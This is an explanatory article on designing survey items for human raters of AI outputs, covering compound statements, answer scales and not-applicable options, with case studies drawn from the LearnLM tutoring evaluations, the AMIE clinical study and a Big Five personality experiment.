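# Writing survey items for rating AI outputs: compound statements, answer scales and not-applicable responses

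## What a rating item measures, and where it can fail

People who build or study AI systems often want to know things that no automatic check can settle, such as whether an explanation is clear or whether a tutor leaves the student any thinking to do. They commonly find out by asking people to read the system's work and fill in a questionnaire about it. The *output* is the work under review, either one response or a whole conversation, and the *rater* is the person who reviews it. An *item* is one statement or question in the questionnaire, together with its answer options. The *construct* is the quality that the item's writer hopes to learn about.

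A rating item records which option a person chose after reading some words about the output. Many errors can make that choice a poor measure of the construct, the quality the item is meant to capture. Survey researchers have studied these errors for decades, mostly in questionnaires about people's own opinions and habits. Much of what they learned applies to rating AI outputs, though some of it needs adjusting.

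### From a summed score to a single statement

Many evaluators use a format that goes back to the American psychologist Rensis Likert. In 1932 he proposed measuring an attitude by asking people to respond to many statements on one subject using a graded set of options, then converting each person's responses to numbers and adding them up. Because the sum was the measurement, misreading a single statement would shift a person's total only slightly, and errors in opposite directions would tend to cancel.

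The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much summing items helps. If any two items correlate at *r*, the total of *k* items has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where reliability is the share of the total's variation that comes from what the items have in common. With *r* at 0.3, a single item has a reliability of 0.30 and a sum of ten has 0.81. Summing reduces only the errors that differ from item to item. If a rater tends to agree with any statement, that tendency shifts every rating in the same direction and remains in the total.

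Today many people use "Likert scale" to mean a single statement with options running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which is more plainly called an *agree-disagree item*. Wilson et al., in *Psychological Methods*, note that the literature commonly confuses the scale with the response format. An evaluator who reports the average of one such item is using Likert's answer options but not his method, and the result depends on how that one item is worded. Averaging over a thousand raters removes errors that differ between raters, but a phrase that misleads most of them will still distort the average.

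### The LearnLM questionnaire

*LearnLM* (LearnLM Team, 2024) is a good running example because it prints the whole questionnaire. In December 2024, the paper compared LearnLM, a version of Gemini that Google trained for teaching, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model LearnLM was trained from. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the ranking matters little now.

The team first wrote 49 scenarios, each with a subject, a learning goal, a character for the student, a plan for the conversation and a set of instructions for the AI tutor. Educators then played the students. Each educator went through a scenario twice, once with LearnLM and once with a rival, in random order and without knowing which was which. Each conversation lasted at least ten turns, and there were 2,360 in total. Finally, a separate pool of experts read the transcripts in pairs and rated them.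 Everyone in both pools had an advanced degree and at least two years' experience as a tutor.

For each conversation, the rater first reported whether the "student" had stayed in character, which it had in 93.2% of transcripts. The rater then responded to 29 statements about the tutor, each on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" with a separate option for "not applicable". Twenty-five of the statements fall into five groups, including cognitive load and active learning, and the other four form an "overall" group. After the second conversation of a pair, the rater answered five questions comparing the two tutors.

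The paper gives conflicting participant numbers. The overview of the method lists 186 people who played students and 248 who rated, but the detailed account of each stage lists 168 and 228. The latest version still contains both sets of numbers. The paper also reports 10,192 expert "assessments" without defining the word. The 2,360 conversations make 1,180 pairs, and about three experts reviewed each pair, which would give about 3,540 reviews of pairs or 7,080 of single conversations. The published total fits best if each expert's two conversation questionnaires and one comparison count as three assessments, which would give about 10,600.

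In May 2025 the same team reused the questionnaire in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with four other models. They kept the scale and the "not applicable" option but dropped the four "overall" items, leaving 25. In this study, 189 educators produced 2,666 conversations and 206 experts supplied 4,306 assessments. Each assessment reviewed a pair, so the total probably represents more rating work than the previous year's 10,192.

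The LearnLM team reported results both by group and by single item. The group averages are closer to what Likert had in mind, but to varying degrees, because "cognitive load" has nine items and "stimulates curiosity" has only three. At the correlation of 0.3 in the earlier example, nine items would give a reliability of 0.79 and three would give 0.56.

### Four steps to an answer

Survey researchers commonly divide answering into four steps: understanding the question, retrieving the relevant information, forming a judgement and fitting that judgement to one of the options. People do not always take these steps in order, and some settle on an answer before they reach the end of the question. Even so, Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, found that the model was still leading to useful research.

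One of LearnLM's scenarios illustrates the steps. A student in an introductory programming course has written a program to count the vowels, consonants, capitals and lower-case letters in a text. The program checks only for lower-case vowels and counts every other character as a consonant, including spaces and punctuation. For the input "Am I a better coder than Steve Jobs?" it reports 9 vowels and 27 consonants, when the sentence has 11 and 17. The student wants a quick fix, but the tutor has been instructed not to give the solution. A tutor might begin by asking what the program does with a question mark, get no real answer, and then explain the fault and write out the corrected line in its next message. The rater would then have to judge the item "The tutor guides the student to discover their own mistakes."

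*Understanding the statement.* *Survey book of the month, February 2011* (Rosenfeld Media, 2011) summarises the standard book on the four steps, by Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski. It breaks this step into smaller tasks, including working out what information the question seeks and linking its key terms to concepts. Here the rater has to decide whether one good question amounts to guiding, and whether "discover" requires that the student succeeded. Two raters who decide differently are answering different questions. The problem is worse with a *compound item*, which covers two or more things but takes a single answer. If the statement is that the tutor is "clear and encouraging", each rater has to decide how to rate a tutor who is only clear. Splitting such items helps at this step and at the judgement step, where the rater would otherwise have to merge two verdicts into one.

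To answer an item, a rater has to find the relevant evidence. In an opinion survey, this means searching one's memory, but a rater with the transcript on screen can search that instead. LearnLM averaged 11 turns per conversation and 174 words per turn, so its side alone came to about 1,900 words, and one short question near the beginning is easy to miss. If the interface hides the transcript once the questionnaire opens, the rater has to rely on memory again. Sometimes the conversation contains nothing relevant, and the rater needs a *not-applicable response* to report that.

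*Judging.* The rater has to weigh the early question against the later giveaway, and needs a standard for doing so. They might compare the tutor with a good human tutor or, without meaning to, with the other AI tutor they have just read. The rater's role also matters. In the 2025 study, the educators who played students ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally at helping them reach their learning goals, while the experts who read the same conversations ranked Gemini first. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but condemned it as a tutor. The two groups answered slightly different questions, so the wording may account for part of the gap, but the result supports the team's decision to separate the roles because playing a student well can conflict with evaluating the tutor. A judgement can also fail because the rater lacks knowledge, as when a historian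 has to vouch for a tutor's chemistry. The item applies to the output but the rater can't judge it, so the accurate answer is a *don't-know response* rather than "not applicable".

*Choosing an option.* Suppose the rater concludes that the tutor guided the student a little and then gave up. The rater might choose "somewhat agree", or might choose the midpoint, which another rater would use to mean "I am not sure". The number of points on the scale affects this choice, as do the *anchors*, the words that give each point its meaning. It also matters whether the item uses agree-disagree options or an *item-specific scale*, whose options name degrees of the quality itself, such as "not at all clear" to "extremely clear". With an item-specific scale, the rater doesn't have to translate a degree of guidance into a degree of agreement. Raters may also change an answer at the last moment because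 they don't want others to see them give it. For example, someone paid by the system's developer could choose a higher rating out of politeness.

### Satisficing

All of this assumes that raters make the effort to find the best answer. Many people often settle for one that seems acceptable, which survey researchers call *satisficing*, a word the economist Herbert Simon coined for decisions in general. Satisficing comes in degrees. A mildly tired rater skims the transcript and stops at the first piece of evidence that supports an answer. A rater who has stopped caring doesn't look for evidence or weigh it, and picks something defensible, perhaps by agreeing with every statement or by marking the same point all the way down the page. Raters can also satisfice by choosing "not applicable" if that takes less effort than giving a rating.

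Tourangeau considers satisficing a useful supplement to the four-step model because it accounts for motivation, which the model neglects. He gives similar credit to research that treats a survey as a kind of conversation, with social sources of error. That idea plausibly applies to rating. In conversation, people assume that a question has a point, so a rater asked how the tutor handled frustration may look for frustration and see it in a student who was only being brief.

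The LearnLM questionnaire could easily have tired raters. For each pair of conversations, they read two long transcripts and then gave 65 answers on a scale. If the estimate of about 3,500 pair reviews is right, the average rater reviewed 14 or 15 pairs and gave between 900 and 1,000 such answers. The raters were experts whom the team had trained for the task, which should have helped, and nothing in the published results shows that they answered carelessly.

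The published averages could hardly reveal a tendency to agree, because all 29 statements are worded so that agreement favours the tutor. Every system scored on the positive side of the scale in every group of items, but that could happen with four decent tutors or with four mediocre ones whose raters tend to agree. Comparisons between systems are more reliable, since a general tendency to agree raises every system's scores. They can still be distorted, however. If a fifth of the answers bear no relation to the output, a true difference of one point between two systems shrinks to 0.8, and a small difference may be lost in the noise.

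### How rating an output differs from giving an opinion

Two people can give different answers about whether taxes are too high and both report their views correctly. But two raters of one transcript are judging the same thing, so if one finds that the tutor contradicted itself and the other finds that it did not, at least one of them has missed something or they have read the item differently. *Inter-rater agreement*, how far different raters give the same output the same answer beyond chance, is therefore evidence about the item as well as the raters. Agreement is harder to interpret when the construct itself is in dispute. After more than 20 interviews and many submissions from schools and companies, the LearnLM team concluded that ideal tutoring is "prohibitively difficult to define" across ages, subjects and cultures. Low agreement on whether a response had "an appropriate length" could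 therefore come from vague wording or from teachers who disagree about teaching.

A second difference is that each rater rates many outputs. A strict rater rates all of them strictly, so a thousand ratings from ten people contain less information than a thousand ratings from a thousand different people. The analysis has to account for this, as LearnLM's did.

Whether an item applies can also change from one transcript to the next, even for the same rater. In a survey about commuting, by contrast, an opening *filter question* can establish whether the later items apply to a respondent, and the answer holds for the rest of the survey. The programming student has already made a mistake when the conversation starts, so a rater can judge an item about discovering mistakes. In another LearnLM scenario, a bored pupil wants a quick explanation of Yorick's skull in *Hamlet* and keeps changing the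 subject. That pupil may never attempt anything that could be wrong, in which case the item would not apply.

Whether an item applies depends partly on the scenario and partly on the system's own behaviour. Suppose two tutors each help a student who has not yet tried a problem. The first immediately gives the full solution, so the student has no reason to try and never does. The second asks for an attempt, gets a wrong one, and responds passably. An item about the quality of the tutor's feedback applies to the second conversation but arguably not to the first, so the second tutor gets a middling score and the first gets none. An item's *coverage* for a system is the share of the system's outputs on which the item received a rating. When coverage differs between systems, their averages describe different sets of conversations. The first tutor's average for feedback will come from the conversations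 in which it let the student try first.

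## Finding and splitting statements that ask two things

*Double Barreled Questions* (Menold, 2020) reports two randomised experiments on compound items and concludes that people may think about only one of the two things asked. A rating given this way looks the same as one from a rater who weighed both.

### How one number hides two judgements

Suppose an evaluator asks raters how far they agree, from 1 to 7, that "The answer is accurate and complete." Model X makes almost no mistakes but leaves out most of what the user needed, so it merits 6 for accuracy and 2 for completeness. Model Y makes some mistakes and leaves some things out, so it merits 4 for each. Assume that every rater would give exactly these scores to two separate items, and that raters differ only in how they combine the two scores into one.

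| What the rater does | Model X | Model Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the two qualities | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Takes the worse quality | 2 | 4 | Y leads by 2 |
| Answers only "accurate" | 6 | 4 | X leads by 2 |

Raters could defend any of these. A rater who takes "and" literally will say that an answer with large gaps isn't accurate *and* complete, however few mistakes it has. One who averages accuracy and completeness treats the statement as a question about general quality.

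Real raters will respond to the statement in different ways. If a share *p* of them rate only accuracy, a share *q* rate whichever quality is worse, and the rest average the two, model X's mean is 4 + 2*p* − 2*q*, while model Y's stays at 4. X therefore wins whenever *p* is larger than *q*, which depends on how the raters interpret the statement. With *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.2, X scores 4.6. If the evaluator had written "complete and accurate" and the same half of the raters had answered only the first word, X would have scored 2.6. Hiring more raters would make either figure more precise, but neither would be a measure of accuracy or of completeness.

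The spread of the ratings is weak evidence of which rules the raters used. If a third of the raters follow each rule, X receives a mixture of 2s, 4s and 6s, while Y receives only 4s. But raters who disagreed about how accurate X was could produce the same spread, so the item alone cannot show which rule anyone used.

With two items, the evaluator gets scores of 6 and 2 for X and 4 and 4 for Y. The evaluator can still average each pair and call the result a tie, or rank each model by its lower score because users can't rely on an answer that fails in either way. The evaluator now makes that choice once and can report it.

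### What compound items look like

The easiest compound items to spot join two qualities with "and", but an item can ask two things without using the word. *ELQA* (2022) describes a collection of questions and answers about the English language. The researchers had people rate 375 answers, some written by people and some by language models, on a scale from 1 to 5. One item asked whether the information in the answer was "a valid response to the question", which the researchers meant to cover both correctness and completeness, as in the example above. If an answer was correct but addressed only half of the question, one rater might call it valid and another might not. An editor who read only the item would see nothing to split. The researchers did separate content from form, by telling raters to ignore style when they judged the information and to ignore the information when they judged the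 style.

When an item contains "or", the rater has to decide whether one of the alternatives is enough. If a tutor offers a superb analogy but no examples, it is unclear how strongly a rater should agree that it "uses examples or analogies". In a negative statement, "or" usually works like "and", so an answer "without errors or omissions" has to be both accurate and complete.

Some evaluators handle items that cover several faults by giving raters a counting rule. In *Reference-based Metrics Disprove Themselves in Question Generation* (2024), people rated the fluency of questions from 0 to 2, taking off one point for one error and two points for two or more. Errors were grammar mistakes, unclear objectives and text that was not a question at all. The rule saves raters from inventing their own, but it has gaps. Two grammar mistakes could count as one error or two, and a sentence that isn't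 a question scores 1, the same as a question with one grammar mistake.

The rule matters a lot in rubrics, the lists of criteria that people or AI models use to grade an answer. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, studied medical rubrics in which some criteria award points for "at least one of" or "all of" a list. If a criterion worth 6 points lists three things and an answer contains one of them, the answer earns all 6 points under "at least one of" and none under "all of". Three separate 2-point criteria would give it 2 points. For criteria that deduct points, the effects reverse. In one set of rubrics, Dixit and Hosseini were able to split 219 "at least one of" criteria, and in 52 cases the answer had met exactly one part and received full points.

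Other items combine a behaviour with its effect, as in "The assistant gives examples that help the user understand." An assistant can give examples that confuse the user, and the user can understand without any. Raters can usually see the behaviour in the response, but they must guess the effect unless the user's next message shows it.

A statement can also contain a condition. To answer "The assistant asks for clarification when appropriate", the rater has to judge whether the request needed clarifying and then whether the assistant asked. If the request was clear and the assistant rightly asked nothing, one rater might strongly agree, another might choose the midpoint and a third might mark "not applicable". *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024) separated the two judgements. Raters assessed a tutor's messages one by one,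 and for each quality they recorded first whether the tutor "should demonstrate" it at that point and then whether it did.

A presupposition is a condition that a statement takes for granted. For example, "The response's citations support its claims" assumes that the response has citations. If it has none, a rater who disagrees seems to be reporting bad citations, and a rater who agrees is reporting citations that don't exist.

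Finally, the anchors of a scale can be compound even when the statement is simple. If a scale for helpfulness runs from "vague and unfriendly" to "specific and friendly", a vague but friendly answer has no obvious place on it, and raters will have to choose a rule for scoring it, as they did for "accurate and complete".

### How to find and split them

Searching a draft for words such as "and", "or", "by", "if" and "when" takes a minute and finds most candidates for splitting, along with many harmless phrases. In LiveMedBench, a medical benchmark with 16,702 criteria, Dixit and Hosseini found that 58.9% of the criteria contained some form of "and" or "or", but estimated that only 7–19% bundled separate requirements. AI models can suggest items to look at, but they are not yet dependable enough to replace the writer's own reading and judgment. When Dixit and Hosseini had five models check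 another medical benchmark, the share of criteria that each model flagged as bundled ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%. The models also disagreed about which criteria were faulty. Their average agreement beyond chance was between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the type of fault, where 1 would be perfect.

The steps below use one statement from Jurenka and colleagues' questionnaire for whole conversations: "The tutor makes the student think by asking questions where appropriate."

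1. *Name the construct.* Do this in a few words, without looking at the statement. Here it might be "leaves the thinking to the student". If the name needs an "and", there are probably two constructs.

2. *Imagine an output that satisfies one half and fails the other.* A tutor that ends every message with "Does that make sense?" asks questions without making anyone think. A tutor that sets a good exercise makes the student think without asking a question. Both are easy to imagine, so the halves are separate. *From Structure to Validity* (2026), which describes a way to have language models write rubrics, uses a similar test: a criterion is ready for scoring only if it contains "exactly one independently fail-able requirement".

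3. *Split the statement.* Each half has to make sense alone, because raters may not see the two together. A guideline in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) splits a criterion about identifying George Washington as the first US president and mentioning that "he" served two terms. The new criterion about the two terms gives Washington's name again. The tutoring statement becomes "The tutor asks the student questions" and "The tutor makes the student think."

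4. *Remove conditions.* "Where appropriate" has already gone. If some conversations give a tutor no reason to ask anything, the evaluator can deal with that through the not-applicable option instead of the wording.

5. *Check that raters can judge each half from what they see.* A transcript shows a tutor's questions but not a student's thoughts. In LearnLM's programming scenario, the educator playing the student had instructions to give minimal answers, so a rating of "makes the student think" would depend partly on the acting. It is safer to describe what the tutor does: "The tutor asks questions that require the student to reason."

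6. *Drop any half that nobody needs.* If no decision depends on whether the tutor asked questions of any kind, that item can go. A program could count the question marks anyway.

The one remaining item still mentions both questions and reasoning, but it passes the test in step 2 because a tutor can't ask questions that require reasoning without asking questions. The rater only has to judge whether the tutor asks such questions.

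Writers often miss compound statements in their own items because they know what they meant. *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (2025) describes testing draft survey questions on software engineers at Google, who read each question aloud, put it in their own words and explained how they would answer. The engineers struggled with some of the drafts, which were double-barrelled or vague.

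### When to stop splitting

Step 2 may not produce an example. It is hard to imagine a response that is clear but not easy to follow, so an item that joins "clear" and "easy to follow" does little harm. Splitting it would do more harm, because raters would answer almost the same question twice and clarity would count double in any average. Deleting one of the phrases is better than splitting the item or leaving it as it is.

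Sometimes two distinct parts belong in one statement because each is of little use alone. *Rubricon* (2026) advises rubric writers to split most criteria that contain "and", but makes an exception for a task that asks for the coordinates of the Imperial Palace in Tokyo. One criterion can require both latitude and longitude because a location needs both. Dixit and Hosseini also point out that an author may intend "all of" or "at least one of". Combined criteria like the coordinates example work well when raters mark them as met or unmet, since a missing latitude then means "unmet". They work less well on a seven-point scale if raters have no rule for scoring an answer that gives only one coordinate.

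An overall item is compound on purpose. When LearnLM's raters rated their agreement with "The tutor is as good as a very good human tutor", the team wanted each expert to weigh everything that matters in a tutor. Such an item belongs alongside specific items and can't replace them, because a low score doesn't show what went wrong. Similarly, *From Structure to Validity* allows a valid criterion with several parts to stay in the rubric as a heading, with scores given to the single requirements beneath it.

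Every split also takes more of the raters' time. Splitting eight of LearnLM's 29 statements in two would add 16 answers to the 65 already required for each pair of conversations, and could tire raters enough to make all their answers worse. This is the practical reason for step 6. In most cases, the writer should keep the half that matters and delete the other.

A last reason to leave an item unchanged is to keep its new scores comparable with its old ones. Once the wording changes, a higher score may come from the new words rather than better outputs, so an evaluator who wants to follow a trend has to keep the old item for a while or run both versions side by side.

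### What the LearnLM team changed, and what it left

Jurenka and colleagues published the first version of the LearnLM questionnaire in May 2024, with 27 statements and a five-point scale. By December, the team had revised it to 29 statements and a seven-point scale. *LearnLM* describes the revision as simplifying the wording and "splitting up several double-barreled items".

Only one of the old statements clearly became two. It asked whether the tutor gave "clear, constructive feedback" when appropriate, "including acknowledging when all or part of the student's response is correct". The new version has one item for clear, constructive feedback and another for acknowledging correct work. This is an improvement because a tutor can praise students generously but explain their mistakes badly. The other additional statement, about response length, has no counterpart in the old list.

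Elsewhere, the team mostly shortened statements by removing a part. The item about the level of the explanations used to cover whether the tutor adjusted that level during the conversation, and now covers only the level. The team cut the phrase "celebrating progress" from the item on encouraging feedback. From an item about frustrated students, they cut a list of examples, joined by "and/or", that included expressing empathy and suggesting remedies. Some other changes had mixed results.

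| May 2024 | December 2024 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| "The tutor keeps the conversation going by giving the student openings to engage" | "The tutor provides opportunities for engagement from the student" | Removes an effect |
| "The tutor doesn't ask the student too many questions, unproductively withholding information" | "The tutor does not withhold information unproductively" | Removes one of two faults |
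| "The tutor makes the student think by asking questions where appropriate" | "The tutor asks questions to encourage the student to think" | Removes a condition and turns an effect into a purpose |
| "The tutor uses narratives, case studies, or analogies as appropriate to illustrate key concepts" | "The tutor's use of narratives, case studies, or analogies effectively illustrates key concepts" | Removes a condition but adds a presupposition |
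| "The tutor breaks information down into manageable chunks" | The tutor "uses bullet points and other formatting" to do this | Adds a second requirement |
| "The tutor expresses uncertainty" | "The tutor expresses uncertainty when appropriate" | Adds a condition |

The first two rows are clear improvements, but the item about chunks got worse. A tutor that explains one small step per message, in plain sentences, fits the old statement but fails half of the new one. A tutor that splits a long lecture into forty bullet points meets that half of the new statement, even though it doesn't do what the old one describes.

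Under the old wording of the uncertainty item, a tutor that was right and had good reason to be certain would score badly for not expressing doubt. The team's new wording fixes that, but the rater now has to work out when doubt was appropriate. Reversing the statement to "The tutor presents doubtful claims as certain" would avoid both problems, because a rater who finds no doubtful claims can disagree. The evaluator would have to reverse the scores and warn raters that agreement now counts against the tutor.

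On a strict reading, eight of the 29 revised statements still join two things that a rater could judge separately. They cover formatting into chunks, being clear and easy to follow, style and structure, logical order that builds on earlier concepts, questions that encourage thinking, clear and constructive feedback, having a plan or objective, and interest and curiosity. Another eight contain a condition or a presupposition. For instance, the statement about guiding the student to discover mistakes no longer includes "where appropriate", but it still assumes that the student made a mistake. Other readers would classify some statements differently and would accept "clear and easy to follow" as a single idea. The 25 statements in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* have the same wording and include 15 of these 16, which were therefore still in use in May 2025.

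Three of the statements show how the steps work on a finished questionnaire.

"The tutor tries to stimulate the student's interest and curiosity" asks about two similar things that can occur separately. In the *Hamlet* scenario, a tutor could hold a bored pupil's interest by comparing Yorick to a comedian the pupil likes, without making the pupil curious about anything in the play. The statement belongs to the group "stimulates curiosity", so the revised version should keep only curiosity: "The tutor tries to make the student curious about the topic." The word "tries" should stay because raters can see an attempt in the transcript more reliably than its success, and the person playing the student is only pretending to be bored.

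The statement *"The tutor provides clear, constructive feedback (whether positive or negative) to the student"* asks whether feedback is clear and whether it is constructive. "That's wrong, try again" is clear but not constructive. Another item already covers whether the tutor's responses are clear, so this one can become "The tutor tells the student how to improve their work." The part in brackets can also go, because a separate item now covers acknowledging what the student got right. The new statement doesn't assume that the tutor gave feedback, so a tutor that ignored a poor answer would get a low rating rather than "not applicable".

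The item *"The tutor presents information in an appropriate style and structure"* covers two things. Under the system instructions for the programming scenario, the tutor should write as though it were messaging the student. A tutor could get that tone right and still give a disorganized explanation. Two other items, on the order of explanations and on formatting, already cover most of what "structure" could mean, so this one can be narrowed to "The tutor's writing style suits the student."

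These changes turn three compound items into three single ones without adding to the raters' work, but they lose some information. If the team cared whether feedback in particular was clear, it would need to keep that half as a separate item.

### When the anchors are compound

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's medical chatbot AMIE at a clinic in Boston. One hundred patients described their symptoms to AMIE before an urgent-care appointment. Three physicians from a panel of eight then rated each conversation, and the study used the median of their ratings.

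Five of their items asked how well AMIE drew out some part of the patient's story, such as the presenting complaint (the problem that brought the patient in) or the family's medical history. Each question covers one task, but the anchors on its five-point scale combine several qualities. The top anchor describes a "thorough, systematic, fluent and professional manner", and the bottom one describes a doctor who seems "unsystematic, unpractised, and unprofessional". Three of the top qualities have a rough opposite at the bottom, but "thorough" has none. An interview that was smooth, orderly and courteous but skipped half the necessary questions doesn't fit either end.

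In principle, a rating of 5 is still informative, because a rater who follows the anchor literally will give it only when all four qualities are present. Lower ratings are harder to interpret because they don't show which qualities were missing. This matters little for drawing out the presenting complaint, where AMIE got the top rating in 97 of 98 conversations. For family history, however, 12 of the 55 rated conversations got less than the top rating, and a developer who wanted to improve AMIE couldn't tell from these ratings whether it had asked too little or asked awkwardly.

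The study's item on patient welfare has a similar problem. Its lowest point applies if the system causes discomfort "AND jeopardises patient safety" (capitals in the original). A pleasant conversation that put the patient in danger would not meet that description. The scale for the *differential diagnosis*, the list of conditions that might explain the symptoms, runs from a poor list that omits the correct diagnosis to a sensible list that includes it. But a list can be sensible given what the patient reported and still omit the correct diagnosis because only a later test could reveal it. Brodeur and colleagues measured separately whether the list contained the correct diagnosis or something very close, which it did in 88 of 98 cases, so this item could have covered only how sensible the list was.

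There was good reason to keep much of this wording, since the items on history-taking and welfare come from an established scheme for assessing doctors that earlier studies of AMIE had also used. In a new questionnaire, it would be enough to rate thoroughness separately for each of the five tasks, from "left out essential questions" to "asked every essential question", and to rate the other three qualities once for the whole conversation. That would make eight items, whereas splitting every anchor by task and quality would make 20, which is excessive.

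The same questionnaire also splits the quality of AMIE's explanations into five items, which cover whether it explained clinical information accurately, clearly, with structure, comprehensively and professionally. Each item has anchors for that quality alone. Of 98 conversations, 93 received the top rating for accuracy, 94 for comprehensiveness, 95 each for clarity and structure, and 96 for professionalism, and nearly all the rest had no rating. These similar results may mean that AMIE explained things well in all five respects, or that the physicians based all five ratings on one good overall impression.

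## Does splitting improve the ratings?

In experiments, splitting a compound item consistently changes the answers, but results are mixed on whether the new answers are better. Whether splitting helps depends largely on how similar the two parts are and on whether the evaluator reports the item alone or adds its score to those of many other items.

### Experiments on survey questions

In two experiments, Menold randomly assigned people to answer either a compound question or a version that kept only one of its parts. The average answers differed between versions, and at least one single-part version had higher *validity*, which is roughly how well scores reflect the quality the writer wants to measure. People took no longer to answer the compound questions and were sometimes quicker. Weighing two things should take longer than weighing one, so the timings fit Menold's conclusion that people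 may answer only one part.

Menold also tested *measurement invariance*, the requirement that two versions of a questionnaire measure the same quality in the same units. The usual model for such a test is

answer = τ + λη + error

Here η is the true level of the quality, the loading λ is how much the answer rises when η rises by one unit, and the intercept τ is the expected answer when η is zero. Two versions have *metric* invariance if each item's loading is the same in both, and *scalar* invariance if the intercepts match too. Menold's versions had neither kind of invariance.

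Suppose "The tutor is clear and encouraging" has an intercept of 4.0, "The tutor is clear" has an intercept of 4.5, and their loadings are equal. If an evaluator switches from the first statement to the second between two releases of a tutor, the second release will score half a point higher even if it is no clearer. If the loadings also differed, the gap between two tutors' ratings under the old wording wouldn't be comparable with the gap under the new wording.

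Menold and Raykov (2022), in *On the Relationship Between Item Stem Formulation and Criterion Validity*, randomly assigned three groups to items with different numbers of statements and again found that wording can affect validity. Neither study shows that every single-part version beats the compound one. Menold found only that "at least one" did, which suggests that it matters which half the writer keeps.

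### A personality test that got no better

The main evidence against splitting comes from the Big Five Inventory-2, a personality questionnaire in which people rate how well 60 short phrases describe them. About half of the phrases contain two descriptions, such as "Can be cold and uncaring". Experts rewrote 55 of the 60 phrases, cutting 29 down to one description and putting the other 26 into simpler language. *Don't Keep It Too Simple* compares the original and simplified versions in 2,234 people from the US and the UK, each randomly assigned to one version. This number excludes about a fifth of the original sample, who failed checks on attention and data quality.

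The two versions were about equally reliable. Cronbach's alpha, which estimates the reliability of a sum from how strongly its items correlate, averaged .86 for the original and .85 for the simplified version. Scores from both were similarly related to life satisfaction, health and income. But the simplified items had a weaker *factor structure*, meaning they fitted the questionnaire's 15 narrow and five broad traits less well. The researchers had to alter the full model substantially before it worked for the simplified items. Results were much the same among the 564 less-educated participants, whom the experts had most wanted to help.

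One reason is that some of the new phrases were vaguer. "Is complex, a deep thinker" became "Thinks a lot about things", which also describes a worrier, and the answers became more closely tied to negative emotions. "Is full of energy" became "Is very active", which overlaps with another item, "Is less active than other people". "Is full of energy" was never compound, so the problem with its replacement is evidence against careless simplification more than against splitting. The experiment can't fully separate the effects of simplifying phrases from those of splitting them.

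Many of the compound phrases also joined near-synonyms. For example, someone who is cold is often uncaring, and adding "uncaring" shows the reader which sense of "cold" is meant. Removing the second word had little benefit and made the intended sense less clear.

Finally, each broad trait is a sum of 12 items, so if one item confuses people, the other 11 dilute the damage.

The wording still changed people's answers. None of the five broad traits had scalar invariance. For 25 of the 60 items, the average answer moved by at least a fifth of a standard deviation, usually towards more agreement. Evaluators should therefore expect an item's average to change when they split it, even if the two parts mean nearly the same thing.

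### When the personality result applies to AI outputs

The personality result applies best to an item that joins two near-synonyms and is used only as part of a score summed over many items. "Clear and easy to follow" might be such an item. But evaluators of AI systems seldom write 12 items about one quality, and they often report single items, as the LearnLM team did alongside its group averages. When a bad item is reported alone, other items can't offset its flaws.

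Many qualities of AI outputs are also less alike than "cold" and "uncaring". *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) found correlations below 0.5 between most pairs of criteria in human ratings from six kinds of text generation. The highest correlation, 0.76, was between how interesting and how enjoyable a dialogue was. For image captions, thoroughness and correctness correlated at 0.41.

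Those correlations give a rough idea of how much information a compound item loses. Suppose two qualities vary equally across outputs and correlate at *ρ*. If a rater averages them perfectly, the score shares (1 + *ρ*)/2 of its variation with each quality. This is 88% when *ρ* is 0.76, so the item does little harm, and about 70% when *ρ* is 0.41. If the rater considers only one quality, the score shares *ρ*² of its variation with the other, which is 58% at 0.76 and 17% at 0.41. An item about whether captions are "thorough and correct" could therefore contain very little information about correctness if the rater considers only thoroughness.

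The correlations come from older systems and can change when the outputs do. A new model that makes fewer mistakes because its answers contain less information would rate higher on accuracy but lower on completeness, even if the two ratings were positively correlated in every earlier model.

An overall rating is the most compound item of all, and it can hide specific problems. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowd workers rate the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them by language models of the time, while another group marked each text for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the request contained lowered it much less, so a developer who saw only the overall scores could easily have missed a problem with facts.

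### Judging a text in pieces

Some researchers have kept the item whole and split the output instead. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tried this on 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles. People wrote some of the summaries, and models that are now long out of date wrote the rest. The only criterion was faithfulness. A summary is unfaithful if it contradicts its source or adds things the source doesn't support. Raters either scored a whole summary at once or marked each clause as faithful or unfaithful. When they marked clauses, the summary's score was the share marked faithful.

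On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters of the same summary averaged 14.0 when they rated the whole summary and 7.8 when they rated clauses. For the stories alone, the averages were 18.5 and 6.8, but the whole-summary scores for stories came from an earlier study with different raters.

A smaller spread can be misleading, because averaging many yes-or-no marks reduces it automatically. If raters marked 20 clauses at random, calling each one faithful nine times out of ten, their scores would have a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points. The correlations between human scores and automatic measures of summary quality are more convincing evidence. For the biomedical summaries, the average uncertainty in these correlations was 0.15 with clause ratings and 0.35 with whole-summary ratings, and random marking would not have made them more stable. Rating clauses added precision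 but did not change how the systems ranked.

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to three criteria. The researchers used 100 questions from real patients, each answered by a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six other physicians rated the answers, with three assigned to each. They rated answers as a whole and also through a sample of up to six sentences. The table gives their agreement beyond chance. The sentence ratings have two figures because the researchers scored them in two ways.

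| Criterion | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

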